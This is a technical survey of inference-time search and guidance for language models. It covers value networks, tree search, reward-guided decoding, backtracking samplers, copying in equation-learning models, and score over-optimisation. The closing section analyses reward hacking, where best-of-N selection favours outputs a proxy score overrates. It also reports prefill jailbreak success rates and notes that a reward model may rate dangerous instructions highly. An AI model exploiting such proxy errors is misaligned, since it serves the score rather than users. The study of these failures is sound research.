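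Seeing earlier programs did help in machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. The method with randomly chosen earlier programs matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in six of ten competitions, while independent sampling did so in only two. For one of the mathematical problems, how people set up the task mattered more than the search. All three methods reached a bound of 0.3521, barely below the earlier record of 0.3523. After the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482.

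## Can a model learn to score unfinished outputs?

TPSR and PG-TD complete partial outputs to score them, which takes many model calls. A second network can instead learn to predict the final score, so one call replaces a whole completion. This learned value function works well when the score depends only on the network's input, and it can save a lot of computation on tasks with many dependent steps. But its predictions influence every token, so even small errors can add up over a long output.

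### Training a value network

The training data come from the base model:

1. The base model writes outputs for a set of training inputs.
2. A scoring procedure rates each finished output.
3. Every partial output along the way gets the final score as its label, so an output of 30 tokens supplies 30 examples.
4. Training adjusts the value network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and these labels.

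If the base model succeeds in 3 of 10 samples that share a beginning, predicting 0.3 for that beginning minimizes the squared error. With enough data, the network therefore learns the average final score over the base model's completions. If the labels are $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of $r$, it learns the value function that the ideal distribution requires.

Reference outputs are unsuitable for training a network to score unfinished outputs when the score compares an output with its reference. Every reference matches itself perfectly, so the network would learn to predict a perfect score for everything. Leblond and colleagues therefore replaced each reference translation in their data with the model's own greedy translation. They also trained the same network to predict the next token, which greatly reduced overfitting.

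A general language model can also rate partial outputs when prompted, but a trained value network can be much more accurate. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, compared the two on Game24, a puzzle in which the player must use each of four given numbers once to make 24. For 4, 8, 9 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × 4 + 8. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B proposed lines of working, and a second model chose among them. With prompted Llama 2 as the second model, the system solved 9.2% of the puzzles, and with prompted GPT-3.5 it solved 21.0%. With a value network trained from Llama 2 on up to 51 scored answers per training puzzle, it solved 64.8%.

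### Using the value during generation

Value-guided beam search ranks partial outputs by a mixture of probability and predicted score:

$$\frac{1-w}{t}\,\log p(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) + w\,V(y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

Here $V$ is the network's prediction and $w$ is its weight. Dividing by the length $t$ offsets the advantage of short outputs. Suppose one partial output of ten tokens has a log-probability of −4 and a predicted score of 0.5, and another of the same length has −6 and 0.8. Ordinary beam search ranks the first higher. With $w = 0.5$, value-guided beam search gives the first 0.05 and the second 0.10, so it ranks the second higher.

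In tree search, the network replaces the rollout. When the search adds a node, it calls the network once and passes the prediction up the path to the root. The rest of the search can stay the same.

The simplest method is token-level guidance, which has no beam or tree. It adds the weighted value to each candidate token's log-probability,

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) + w\,V(y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

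and then takes the highest-scoring token or samples from the adjusted probabilities. Each token is final, so the method cannot recover if the network misjudges one.

### Scores a network can predict

In 2021, Leblond and colleagues tested value networks on translation from English into German and French. Their goals included BLEU, which requires a human reference translation, and their own score, which compares a translation with the original sentence. The value-based methods and ranked sampling could use 50 network calls per token, while beam search used four. They also tested tree search with rollouts, which takes more computation, to see how much accuracy the value network loses.

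| | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Source-based, German | Source-based, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 25.99 | 38.70 | 83.02 | 84.22 |
| Beam search | 27.75 | 39.24 | 83.40 | 84.48 |
| Value-guided beam search | 27.17 | 39.33 | 85.10 | 85.80 |
| Samples ranked by value | 26.03 | 38.67 | 84.49 | 85.68 |
| Tree search with value | 27.47 | 39.12 | 84.97 | 86.31 |
| Samples ranked by true score | – | – | 85.11 | 86.12 |
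| Tree search with rollouts | – | – | 85.76 | 86.87 |

Beam search had the best BLEU score in German and practically tied for first in French, with far less computation. On the source-based score, the three value-based methods beat beam search by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Beam search does not optimize either score, so the difference between the two results must come from how well the value networks predict each score.

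To find out what made BLEU hard to predict, the researchers trained networks on different inputs and measured their average error, with BLEU on a scale of 0 to 1:

| The network reads | Unfinished translation | Finished translation |
|---|---|---|
| The source sentence | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| The reference translation | 0.065 | 0.002 |

With only the source sentence, the network did no better on finished translations than on unfinished ones, so its main problem was judging similarity to a reference it could not see, rather than predicting how a translation would continue. To compensate, the researchers trained the network to imitate the internal representations of one that could read the reference. This reduced the error considerably, but the BLEU results in the table already include this training.

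The quality of the value network also determined how the tree search should use it. For the source-based score, passing the highest value up the tree, as TPSR does, worked best. For BLEU, passing up the average worked better because it reduces the effect of a single overestimate. TPSR can use the maximum because its scores come from finished equations.

A larger search budget helped with the source-based score, but with BLEU it soon made translations worse. Whenever the true score was available, using it was better than predicting it. In both languages, with 300 calls per token, ranking samples by the true source-based score beat value-guided beam search and tree search with a value network.

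A value network for equations, such as the critic in DGSR-MCTS, avoids the problem of BLEU needing a reference, because an equation's fit can be measured without one.

### What tree search saves

Feng and colleagues compared methods by the number of tokens they generate, because counting only finished answers leaves out the computation used to explore alternatives. In their Game24 tree, each branch is a line of working, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and each node has at most 20 branches. When a method produced several finished answers, a second trained network scored the answers and chose among them.

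| Method | Answers | Tokens per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random paths through one tree | 1 | 100 | 9.7% |
| | 50 | 2,000 | 69.9% |
| Tree search, one tree | 1 | 400 | 64.4% |
| | 50 | 1,400 | 69.9% |
| Free samples | 10 | 800 | 50.8% |
| | 50 | 4,000 | 78.5% |
| | 100 | 7,900 | 84.5% |
| Tree search, new tree each time | 10 | 4,100 | 82.9% |
| | 20 | 8,300 | 84.3% |

A single tree search solved 64.4% of the puzzles, while a single random path solved 9.7%. With 50 answers each, both reached 69.9%. Both chose from the same limited set of lines, so neither could find a solution that required a line missing from the tree. Free samples solved well over 70%, as did tree search with a new tree for each answer. At about 4,000 tokens, tree search with new trees was four points ahead of free samples, but at about 8,000 the lead was gone. The value network therefore saved the most computation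 when the budget was small.

A comparison across tasks shows that the tree was not responsible for the advantage on Game24. The table gives the percentage of problems solved or games won, with the number of generated tokens in brackets. "Best value" means always taking the step with the highest predicted value, without further search.

| Task | Maximum steps | Scored samples | Best value | Tree search |
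|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 4 | 50.6 (684) | 64.8 (369) | 63.3 (412) |
| GSM8K word problems | 8 | 52.3 (500) | 52.5 (485) | 51.9 (561) |
| Logic problems | 15 | 83.2 (273) | 94.4 (126) | 99.4 (190) |
| Chess endgames | 50 | 73.8 (782) | 67.8 (402) | 96.9 (797) |

On Game24, choosing the option with the highest estimated value was enough. On the word problems, neither the value network nor tree search improved results for the same amount of computation. Tree search was clearly better on the logic problems and especially in chess, where a move's value may become clear only many moves later.

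The experiment also included a task with one token per step, in which GPT-2 wrote answers of up to 64 tokens and a reward model scored them. Plain greedy decoding scored 0.32. Choosing the token with the highest predicted value scored −1.30. One answer it produced, to a question about careers, was a barely grammatical string of job titles and policy topics. Tree search scored 2.22 with 186 model calls. The best of 50 samples scored slightly higher, at 2.41, but took 2,900 calls. Tree search probably avoided the nonsense because its selection rule also uses the base model's probabilities.

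Token counts leave out the calls to the value network, which can take longer than generation. In the token-level tree, the base model took 0.067 seconds to propose the candidates at a node, and a separate value network took 2.02 seconds to rate them. When one network did both and could reuse its stored calculations, rating took 0.074 seconds. On Game24, tree search with separate networks took 134 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 87 seconds for ten free samples per puzzle and 79 seconds for taking the best value.

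The value network also depends on the base model to propose the options it scores. Tree search solved 41.6% of the Game24 puzzles with a limit of 6 branches, 63.3% with 20, and 74.5% with 50.

### Judges of finished answers

For many goals, such as helpfulness, the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Training makes the difference between the two scores match the preference by minimising

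$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^{w}) - r(y^{l})\big)$$

where $y^w$ is the preferred answer, $y^l$ is the other, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Every answer in the data is complete, so the scores for partial answers can be arbitrary, as Rashid and colleagues proved. Some systems nevertheless use the reward model as $V$ in token-level guidance.

In practice, the scores seem far from arbitrary. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tests ARGS, a method that guides each token in this way, on Llama 3.1 8B with a recent reward model. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers on two sets of exam questions. The last column gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker had already written the start of a harmful answer, so lower is better.

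| | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 84.0 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| ARGS | 92.0 | 51.4 | 43.1 |
| Best-of-64 | 92.8 | 52.5 | 34.3 |

On the exam questions, ARGS gained almost as much as best-of-64, which uses the same reward model on finished answers. Against the attacks, it gained only about half as much. The theorem describes what training permits, but when a reward model is based on a capable language model, some of its ability to score finished answers evidently carries over to unfinished text.

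Rashid and colleagues proposed training the reward model on the beginnings of answers as well as on complete answers. If people preferred one answer to another, the first $i$ tokens of the preferred answer are treated as preferred to the first $i$ tokens of the other, for every $i$. The score of a beginning then reflects how often answers that start with it were preferred in the data.

This introduces a different error, which *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, a follow-up from largely the same group, illustrates with four answers. The best answer beats answer B, and B beats two poor answers that begin like the best one. The shared beginning therefore wins only one of three comparisons against B's beginning and gets the lower score, even though it can lead to the best answer. The follow-up instead trains the network so that the value of a partial answer equals the highest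 value among its one-token extensions. Applying this rule repeatedly gives each beginning the score of its best possible completion.

The same network rates every possible next token in one call. Generating a summary took 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for a method that calls the reward model separately for each candidate.

### Reward models that work token by token

A small language model can itself serve as the reward model. Chen and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion weights to guide larger models that answer questions about images. The reward for each token is the log-probability that the small model gives it, so the adjusted probability is proportional to

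$$p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)\; p_{\text{reward}}(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)^{w}$$

Suppose the larger model describes a traffic light as "green" with probability 0.7 and "red" with probability 0.3, while the small model gives these words 0.2 and 0.8. With $w = 1$, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, so "red" becomes more likely, at 63% after normalization.

In training, the rewards across the preferred answer in each pair must add up to more than those across the other answer. The researchers made these pairs without human judges. They asked the larger model about several altered versions of an image, had it merge its answers, and treated the merged answer as better than the one it had given for the original image. Training the small model took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for three methods that fine-tune the larger model. For LLaVA-1.5, guidance improved results by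 up to 8.6% on MM-Vet, a general test, and 6.7% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects not in the image.

In *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025), Zhang, Hong and Yu built the reward model into the base model as an extra channel, leaving the existing weights unchanged. The combined network predicts the final reward after every token with almost no extra computation. At each decision, it explores a small tree of continuations, usually ten tokens per branch, and follows the branch that leads to the highest predicted reward. On three sets of general requests, its answers were judged better than those from greedy decoding 79.7% of the time.

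In theory, generating with a tree that has four branches per node and 64 endings takes only three times as long, because the tree has three levels and a computer can process each level in parallel. The total computation grows much more, since the three levels contain 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 continuations, although the next decision can reuse some of them. Because of this extra computation, best-of-N with a similar amount of computation would be a better comparison than greedy decoding and would show more clearly how much the token-level predictions contribute.

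### Intervening only where the model is unsure

Models generate most tokens with little uncertainty. A common measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is about 0.1 if one token has a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, and 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about 80% of the tokens in written reasoning have low entropy, while the rest include words such as "thus" and "however" that can change the direction of an argument.

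*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses the reward model only at uncertain points, where the entropy exceeds a threshold. At each one, the method tries several steering tokens, lets the base model continue from each until the next uncertain point, and keeps the segment with the highest reward. The reward model still scores unfinished answers, but much less often than in ARGS.

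*Entropy-Tree* uses no learned score. At an uncertain token, it follows several of the most probable options, unless the model's attention pattern suggests that the token is unimportant. It stops branching at 20 endings. Wei and colleagues compared this method with 20 independent samples on seven benchmarks, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. *Entropy-Tree* had the higher pass@20 in 15 of the 21 comparisons, tied in four and lost in two.

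| pass@20 | Independent samples | Entropy-Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH-500 | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| 14B, MATH-500 | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Most gains were small, and the largest, on AIME 2025, was a difference of four problems out of 30. Branching at random positions did clearly worse on MATH-500 with the 7B model, which is stronger evidence that the base model's uncertainty helps locate the decisions worth exploring. A value network could also score outputs mainly at these points, which would reduce the number of calls and the chances for error.

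### Small errors over many tokens

Token-level guidance can fail even when the value network is nearly right everywhere. In the earlier example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the network overrates partial outputs that end in the letter a by 10%, so the sampler writes too many a's. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a fractional overestimate $\varepsilon$ and output length $H$, the distance between the sampler's distribution and the ideal one grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it reaches a constant level. Keeping $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ the same for an output four times as long requires halving $\varepsilon$.

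In another of their examples, guidance has no effect. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score is the share of 1s. With $\beta = 1/H$, the ideal sampler writes a 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the value network's rating ignores only the newest token. Then 0 and 1 always get the same rating, and the sampler writes a 1 only half the time, even though the rating is never wrong by more than a factor of two.

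Errors do not accumulate if the value before each token equals the average of the values after it, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The ideal rule multiplies each token's probability by the new value divided by the old one. Over a whole output, each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and only errors in the final value matter. A network trained to predict scores need not satisfy this condition. In the letter example, if the previous letter was a b, the average after a token is 5% higher than the value before it.

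### Deleting tokens

The late value network does contain useful information, because it shows whether the previous token was a good one. A sampler can use this information if it is allowed to delete tokens. The algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, VGB, chooses at every step between adding a token and removing the last one:

- It adds the token $y_{t+1}$ with a weight of $p(y_{t+1} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)\,V(y_1, \dots, y_{t+1})$, as in ordinary guidance.
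- It removes the token $y_t$ with a weight of $V(y_1, \dots, y_t)$.

The theoretical version also pauses at random half the time, which does not affect these proportions. With the late network, VGB removes a token 41% of the time if it is a 1 and 65% if it is a 0. In the letter example, the overestimate makes VGB add an a too often, but it also makes VGB remove an a more often.

If the last step uses the true score, these corrections are exact in the long run. Multiplying both weights by the base model's probability for the text before the step shows that the sampler moves between a partial output and its extension equally often in both directions, with a frequency proportional to the extension's probability times its value. A finished output connects to only one partial output, so the sampler visits it in proportion to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the ideal distribution. Errors in the intermediate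 values affect how long the sampler takes to reach this distribution, but don't change the distribution.

VGB makes generation slower. With a perfect value network, the weights for adding and removing a token are equal, so the length of the text changes like a random walk. Reaching length $H$ takes on the order of $H^2$ steps, or about 10,000 for 100 tokens. The proof gives a similar bound for imperfect networks if every estimated value is within a fixed factor of the true one. If errors are small only on average, the guarantee is weaker. VGB still gives most good outputs a reasonable probability, so best-of-N can find them, but the proven upper bound on the number of steps grows as $H^5$.

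An experiment in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) suggests that deleting several tokens can help because, in many cases, the cause of a mistake is several tokens earlier than the mistake. The experiment started from texts that a language model had written up to the point just before a mistake. Continuing directly gave a correct result 33.1% of the time. Deleting one token first raised this to 36.6%, deleting four to 59.1%, and deleting eight to 79.0%.

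Rohatgi and colleagues tested a version of VGB that stops as soon as it finishes an output, which saves time but can bias the results. On the letter task, with trained value networks, it stayed closer to the ideal distribution than token-level guidance did, and its advantage grew with length. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the ideal distribution of lengths better (an error of 70 instead of 92) but produced about the same number of different test cases.

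VGB can also help when there is no trained network. To write sentences without the letter e, the usual method blocks every token that contains it, which can lead the model into awkward phrases. VGB can go back and choose another beginning, and GPT-4o-mini generally rated its sentences as more coherent. VGB usually needed more computation than token-level guidance, though it was faster on an artificial task in which some positions were very hard to evaluate but later ones revealed whether the earlier choices had been right. The language-model experiments used small models, and the sentences without an e were only 32 tokens long. It remains to be tested whether the extra steps are practical for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

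## Does feedback lead a model to equations it has not seen in training?

Tree search and token-level guidance choose among continuations that the base model proposes. If the model proposes little beyond the equations in its training data, scoring them can only identify the best of those. A program generates the training equations for an equation model, so researchers have the full list and can measure how much the model copies. Sato and Sato did this for NeSymReS. Without feedback, nearly all of its outputs had the structure of a training equation. Feedback led to many more new structures, but most of them fit the data poorly.

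### Choosing the last token

Sato and Sato first examined the theoretical question of whether a transformer can choose each token by working out how well the resulting equation would fit the table. They studied what should be the easiest case, an equation that lacks only its last token. This token must be a variable or a constant, and the task is to find the one that gives the smallest error.

They proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for equations of every length, even if the width of the layers grows as a fixed power of the length. The proof assumes that one class of problems, NC¹, contains problems outside another class, TC⁰. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of steps, however long the input, if each gate can count over any number of inputs.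 In NC¹, each gate reads only a few inputs, but the number of steps can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The theorem builds on *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), which showed that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.

Deciding whether a logical formula is true is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. The proof turns any such formula into an equation with a missing last token, using a table with only two rows:

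| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

In both rows, $x_1 - x_2$ is 1 and $x_1 x_2$ is 0, so these expressions can stand for "true" and "false". Multiplication then works as "and", and subtracting an expression from $x_1 - x_2$ works as "not". For example, "true and not false" becomes

$$(x_1 - x_2)\,\big((x_1 - x_2) - x_1 x_2\big) + \;?$$

The part before the plus sign equals 1 in both rows. To match $y$, the last token must equal 0 in the first row and −1 in the second, so the token is $x_2$. If the formula were false, that part would equal 0 and the right token would be $x_1$. A model that always chose the right token could therefore evaluate any logical formula.

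The theorem guarantees a failure only beyond some length, which the proof does not specify, so it may not apply to equations of practical size. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* also shows that a transformer with $2d$ layers can evaluate any circuit of this kind that is $d$ levels deep. NeSymReS's training equations are generated from random trees with at most six levels, and 12 layers would be enough to evaluate a logical formula of that depth. Arithmetic on a real table is harder than logic, and training might not find such a solution, but the theorem does not rule one out.

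Failures could also be rare, since a single wrong answer is enough to satisfy the theorem. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can face such a worst-case limit and still be right on almost all inputs. They trained small transformers to combine a long chain of elements in order without writing down intermediate results. Accuracy stayed high until the chain became too long for the number of layers, and models with more layers could handle longer chains. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved that some problems believed to be unsolvable at any fixed depth can be solved if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

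The theorem covers a single pass through the network without outside help. A program can easily solve the problem by trying every possible last token and calculating the errors, since five variables and a constant give only six options. TPSR makes this kind of check, but only for the three tokens to which the base model assigns the highest probability.

### How much do equation models copy?

The theorem does not predict copying, because a model that cannot check its tokens against the data might still write new equations. Sato and Sato tested for copying separately. They call the tendency to repeat training equations "reproduction bias" and count an output as a copy if it matches a training expression once all constants are removed.

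Different ways of writing the same function could distort this count. If the training data contained $x_1^2 + x_1 x_2$, then the equivalent $x_1(x_1 + x_2)$ would count as new. The first experiment therefore used only addition, subtraction, sine, cosine, tangent and the exponential function, chosen so that different structures always compute different functions.

The researchers trained NeSymReS on 100,000 such equations for 1,000 passes. They then gave it tables from 150 equations whose structures did not appear in the training data, so a correct answer had to have a new structure. With a beam size of 5, more than 97% of the outputs copied structures from the training data. The model also fit these tables much worse than tables from 150 equations drawn without this filter, most of which had familiar structures.

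The training setup explains part of this result. A model that matched its training data perfectly would write only those 100,000 structures, and 1,000 passes bring a model close to that point. The difference in fit may also come from the difficulty of the missing structures. A random generator often repeats short structures, so the ones missing from its output are probably longer and harder than average.

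Another experiment, closer to normal practice, used transformer4sr, a similar model with ten operators and six variables, and training sets of up to 1.5 million equations. On 300 unseen equations, less than 6% of its outputs had new structures. The figure was still below 12% when familiar structures with constants in new places also counted as new. Copying was worst with 100,000 or 200,000 training equations, and beyond a certain size, adding data no longer reduced it. Training for 10 passes instead of 100 reduced copying only slightly, so repetition cannot fully explain it. But even the largest training set was small compared with the roughly 225 million equations used to train the original NeSymReS.

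### Prompting with verified parts

Sato and Sato then compared several ways of using more computation at test time. One was their own method, NSR-gvs (neural symbolic regression guided by verified subtrees), which assumes that equations that fit the same data well tend to share parts.

The method needs a specially trained version of NeSymReS. During training, the prompt contains random parts of the correct equation, and the model learns to write equations that include them. At test time, the correct equation is unknown, so the method collects promising parts as it goes:

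1. The model writes an equation from the table alone.
2. The system fits the constants and calculates R².
3. It splits the equation into all its sub-expressions. The score of each sub-expression is the average R² of the equations that have contained it so far.
4. It draws sub-expressions for the next prompt from a pool of up to 39 with high scores and 9 random ones, which preserve some variety.
5. The model writes a new equation from the table and this prompt, and the process returns to step 2.

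For example, if sin(x₁) has appeared in three equations with R² values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the system gives it a score of 0.6. The feedback therefore applies to part of an equation, whereas in TPSR it applies to a sequence of tokens starting at the beginning of the equation. After 30 rounds, the system returns the equation with the best fit.

A theorem guarantees that a version of this loop eventually finds an equation almost as good as the best one. But the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible equations, so the guarantee is no better than that of trying every equation.

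### New structures and good fits

The table shows the results on the 150 equations with unseen structures. "Good fit" means an R² above 0.99 on new points. All figures except the times are percentages of outputs.

| | New structure | Good fit | Both | Time per equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.3 | 13.4 | 0.5 | under 1 minute |
| Beam search, size 5 | 2.9 | 18.3 | 0.7 | under 1 minute |
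| Beam search, size 150 | 10.0 | 32.6 | 6.3 | under 1 minute |
| TPSR | 27.6 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 3–10 minutes |
| NSR-gvs | 39.2 | 28.1 | 8.7 | 3–10 minutes |
| NSR-gvs with TPSR | 57.1 | 36.2 | 12.8 | 2–5 hours |

The third column matters most because an output without a new structure is the wrong equation here, even if it fits well. With a beam size of 5, nearly all the good fits were copied structures with adjusted constants.

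TPSR wrote far more new structures than ordinary decoding. It had fewer good fits than decoding with a beam of 5 but slightly more than greedy decoding, which is the fairer comparison because TPSR completes its equations greedily. But the share of outputs that were both new and a good fit stayed at about 2 in 450 runs. Almost all the new structures replaced copies of training structures that also fit poorly. This is expected because TPSR always has the greedy equation among its candidates and returns the one with the best score. It therefore tends to keep a familiar equation that fits well, and if there is none, it often returns a new one that fits only slightly better than the familiar ones.

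The large beam produced the opposite pattern, with many more good fits but few new structures. NSR-gvs also generates 150 candidates, from 30 rounds with a beam size of 5. It produced four times as many new structures as the large beam but fewer good fits, and only slightly more equations that were both new and good fits. The combination had the highest figures in all three columns. However, it took hours per equation and ran only once, and its 3.6-point lead over the large beam in good fits amounts to about five equations.

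Even correct information about the answer can make the fit worse. NSRwH, a version of NeSymReS that accepts hints, received parts of the true equation. The share of new structures rose to 27.3%, but the share of good fits was 9.2%, half that of ordinary NeSymReS with the same beam size. The model used the hints to write different equations but could not combine those parts into the right one.

The test of TPSR was limited to the default three rounds per token, and Shojaee and colleagues had found that the number of rounds mattered more than any other search setting. Completing equations with a beam size of 5 instead of 1 raised the share of good fits to 20.2%. But when Sato and Sato compared methods that generated similar numbers of candidates, larger beams without a tree search still produced better fits. Shojaee and colleagues had found the reverse when they compared TPSR with sampling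 from E2E on physics equations. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different base models and compared TPSR with different alternatives.

The small training set and the restricted operators do not seem to explain TPSR's weak results. The researchers also trained on 10 million equations with all the usual operators and tested on 91 physics equations, 100 equations with five variables, and 35 real data sets. TPSR improved slightly relative to the other methods, but the large beam and the combination still did better. This test measured only fit, so it does not show whether the models copied less after training on more data.

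### When the right token is not among the proposals

Suppose the three tokens that TPSR considers at each position include the right one 95% of the time, independently of the other positions. For an equation of 15 tokens, the search can then reach the right answer in only 46% of cases, however many rounds it runs. Even when the search tries an unusual token, the base model generates the rest of the equation and may return to a familiar structure. How much feedback helps therefore depends on how well the base model's proposals cover the right equations, and here they cover new structures poorly.

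Misleading proposals from a trained model can make a search for formulas less effective than using no proposals at all. In the tests by Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, an exhaustive search through small formulas without a trained model recovered the same share of formulas wherever the data came from. TPSR matched it on data from its base model's training range but fell far behind on other data. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* reports a similar weakness in a transformer trained on compact formulas. That model extrapolated better than earlier transformers, but did worse than search-based methods when the inputs were on very different scales from its training data.

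### Can models write new equations at all?

Other experiments suggest that models need not copy training equations as much as NeSymReS did in the first experiment. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues trained a transformer on up to 16 million small equations, keeping only one version of each function. The largest model recovered 15% of its training equations and 13% of held-out equations from the same source, so having seen an equation made little difference. As the training set grew from 1 million to 16 million equations, recovery of Feynman physics formulas rose from 34% to 50%, with no sign of levelling off.

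The Feynman formulas are weaker evidence about copying than the held-out equations, although the same model appears to copy much more on them. About half of the formulas were in its training data, and these made up 83% of those it recovered. This means it recovered roughly 80% of the formulas it had seen and 18% of the others. But the training data consisted of small equations, so the formulas it had seen were probably the simpler ones, which could also explain the gap. The comparison on held-out equations avoids this problem.

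Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, varied how far the test problems were from the training data. They listed about 7 million arithmetic programs with one variable and up to six operators, trained transformers on a million of them, and tested on others. A program counted as correct only if it matched all 1,000 given data points. With varied training data, the model solved 19% of unseen problems in one attempt and 47% in ten. Some of these successes may amount to copying, because a training program can compute the same function as a test program but be written differently.

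In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on the 80% of programs with the most typical structures and tested them on the rest. The success rate in one attempt was 13.0%, compared with 18.8% on unseen programs with typical structures. When the researchers instead divided programs by the shape of their graphs, the success rate did not drop. The models could therefore produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar structures, but had more trouble with unfamiliar structures. Larger models did better on both kinds of structure, but each further equal gain required several times as much computation, and the gap between the two kinds did not close. The researchers suggest leaving the invention of new structures to evolutionary search, but they did not test any search method.

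A transformer can also propose changes within such a search, but its training data biases what it proposes. *TSGP-2* (Anthes, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of genetic programming in which a transformer reads an equation and writes a variation with similar values. In the original system, 83% of the equations in the training data behaved almost like straight lines or flat planes on their inputs. The new version reduced this to 37%, and did significantly better on 7 of 16 Feynman problems and significantly worse on none. Selection by fit eventually led the original system to curved functions too, but it took 16 generations, compared with 11 for the new version.

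Ordinary genetic programming, which makes random changes, proposed the most strongly curved equations. Most were poor, and selection discarded them. Anthes and colleagues conclude that unusual proposals help only if they are relevant to the problem. This agrees with the results for TPSR on unseen structures. In *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), a transformer proposes several rough forms of the equation and a separate symbolic search continues from them, so the final equation need not be one the transformer would have written.

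For general language models, researchers usually cannot measure copying in this way because they do not have a full list of the training data. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) notes that such a model may recall a formula from the variable names or the problem description. A result better than any published one, such as AlphaEvolve's improvement on Strassen's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, is stronger evidence of novelty. Feedback can therefore lead to something new when the base model is strong enough to propose useful changes and the search can build on them.

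## When does optimising the score make outputs worse?

Search and selection favour high-scoring outputs, including those that are scored highly by mistake. If the score differs from the task goal, feedback replaces the mismatch between the training data and the goal with one between the score and the goal. Beyond some point, optimising the score further can make the outputs worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

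### How a score can differ from the goal

Even an exact score can favour worse outputs if it uses too little data. If a formula is linear in its $k$ constants and includes the true formula as a special case, least-squares fitting to $n$ noisy rows gives an average squared error of $1 - k/n$ times the noise variance on those rows, and $1 + k/n$ times the noise variance on new measurements at the same points. With 20 rows, these factors are 0.9 and 1.1 for two constants, but 0.5 and 1.5 for ten. A search that scores formulas only by their fit to the given rows will therefore choose the longer one, as TPSR tended to do without its length penalty.

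When a model's programs are selected by testing, having too few tests may stop extra samples from helping without making the results worse. Suppose 0.1% of the programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass all the visible tests. On average, one in eleven of the programs that pass is correct, however many the model writes.

A learned score, such as a reward model's, has errors of its own and may badly overrate unusual outputs.

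A score can also omit part of what the user wants. A reward model trained only on helpfulness may give its highest score to clear instructions for something dangerous. Training it to measure helpfulness more accurately would not solve this.

### Why more samples select for errors

Suppose 89.9% of a model's outputs are mediocre, 10% are good, and 0.1% have a serious flaw that the score misses. Mediocre, good and flawed outputs score 0.5, 0.9 and 1, but their true quality is 0.5, 1 and 0 respectively. Best-of-N returns a flawed output if any sample is flawed, and otherwise a good one if any sample is good.

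| N | Mediocre | Good | Flawed | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 34.5% | 64.5% | 1.0% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 38 | 1.7% | 94.5% | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.96 | 0.37 |

At first, extra samples mostly replace mediocre outputs with good ones. Once a good output is almost certain to appear, further samples mainly increase the chance of finding a flawed one.

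In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) say that hacking occurs if there is a setting beyond which true quality falls while the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising. They call that setting the hacking threshold. In the example, it is 38 samples.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so each score can be replaced by its percentile $u$ among the base model's outputs. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality at that percentile, the expected quality of the chosen output is

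$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As N grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores. With 64 samples, about half of the chosen outputs come from the top 1%. If quality falls as the score rises at the very top of the range, $V(N)$ must eventually fall. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the typical rise and then fall in $V(N)$ occurs when, in addition, quality rises with the score at the bottom of the range.

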